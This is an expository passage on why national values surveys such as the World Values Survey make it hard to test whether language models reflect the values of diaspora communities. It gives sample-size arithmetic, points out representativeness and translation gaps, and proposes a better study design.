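Studies that compare language models with the values of a particular diaspora are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Wightman and colleagues, who found a small gap by migration background in Europe, but their categories were too broad to show whether a model that fits Germans and Turks also fits Turkish Germans.

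Surveys like the World Values Survey sample the people living in each country, which makes it difficult to study people who have moved between countries. The answers of a woman who moved from Turkey to Germany go into the German average. Suppose people like her make up 2 percent of the population and differ from everyone else by 3 points on a ten-point question. They shift the national average by only 0.06 points, so a model could match that average almost perfectly and still be about 3 points off for them.

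Analyzing a small minority separately doesn't help much, because a sample of 1,500 would contain only about 30 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. Combining countries doesn't add many people. If a community makes up 0.5 percent of the population in each of six countries, 9,000 interviews would reach about 45 members, for a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. A national sample in China would probably include nobody from a group as small as the Dulong.

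Those few people may also be unrepresentative. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the national samples as representative for gender, age, education and religion, but don't mention origin. Survey organisations translate the questions into a country's main languages, which could exclude recent arrivals who don't speak them well. Researchers who combine countries also need each survey to record respondents' and their parents' birthplaces in the same way, and have to check that the questions mean the same thing in each language.

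A better study would recruit members of one community in several countries, let them choose the interview language, and ask the same questions of people in the country they or their families left. This matters because a diaspora's values need not lie between those of the two countries. Suppose people rate the acceptability of divorce at 4 out of 10 on average in the old country and 8 in the new one. A model told that someone belongs to both countries might output 6. The migrants themselves might average 7.5 after decades abroad, or 3 if they have kept strict views that people in the old country have since abandoned.
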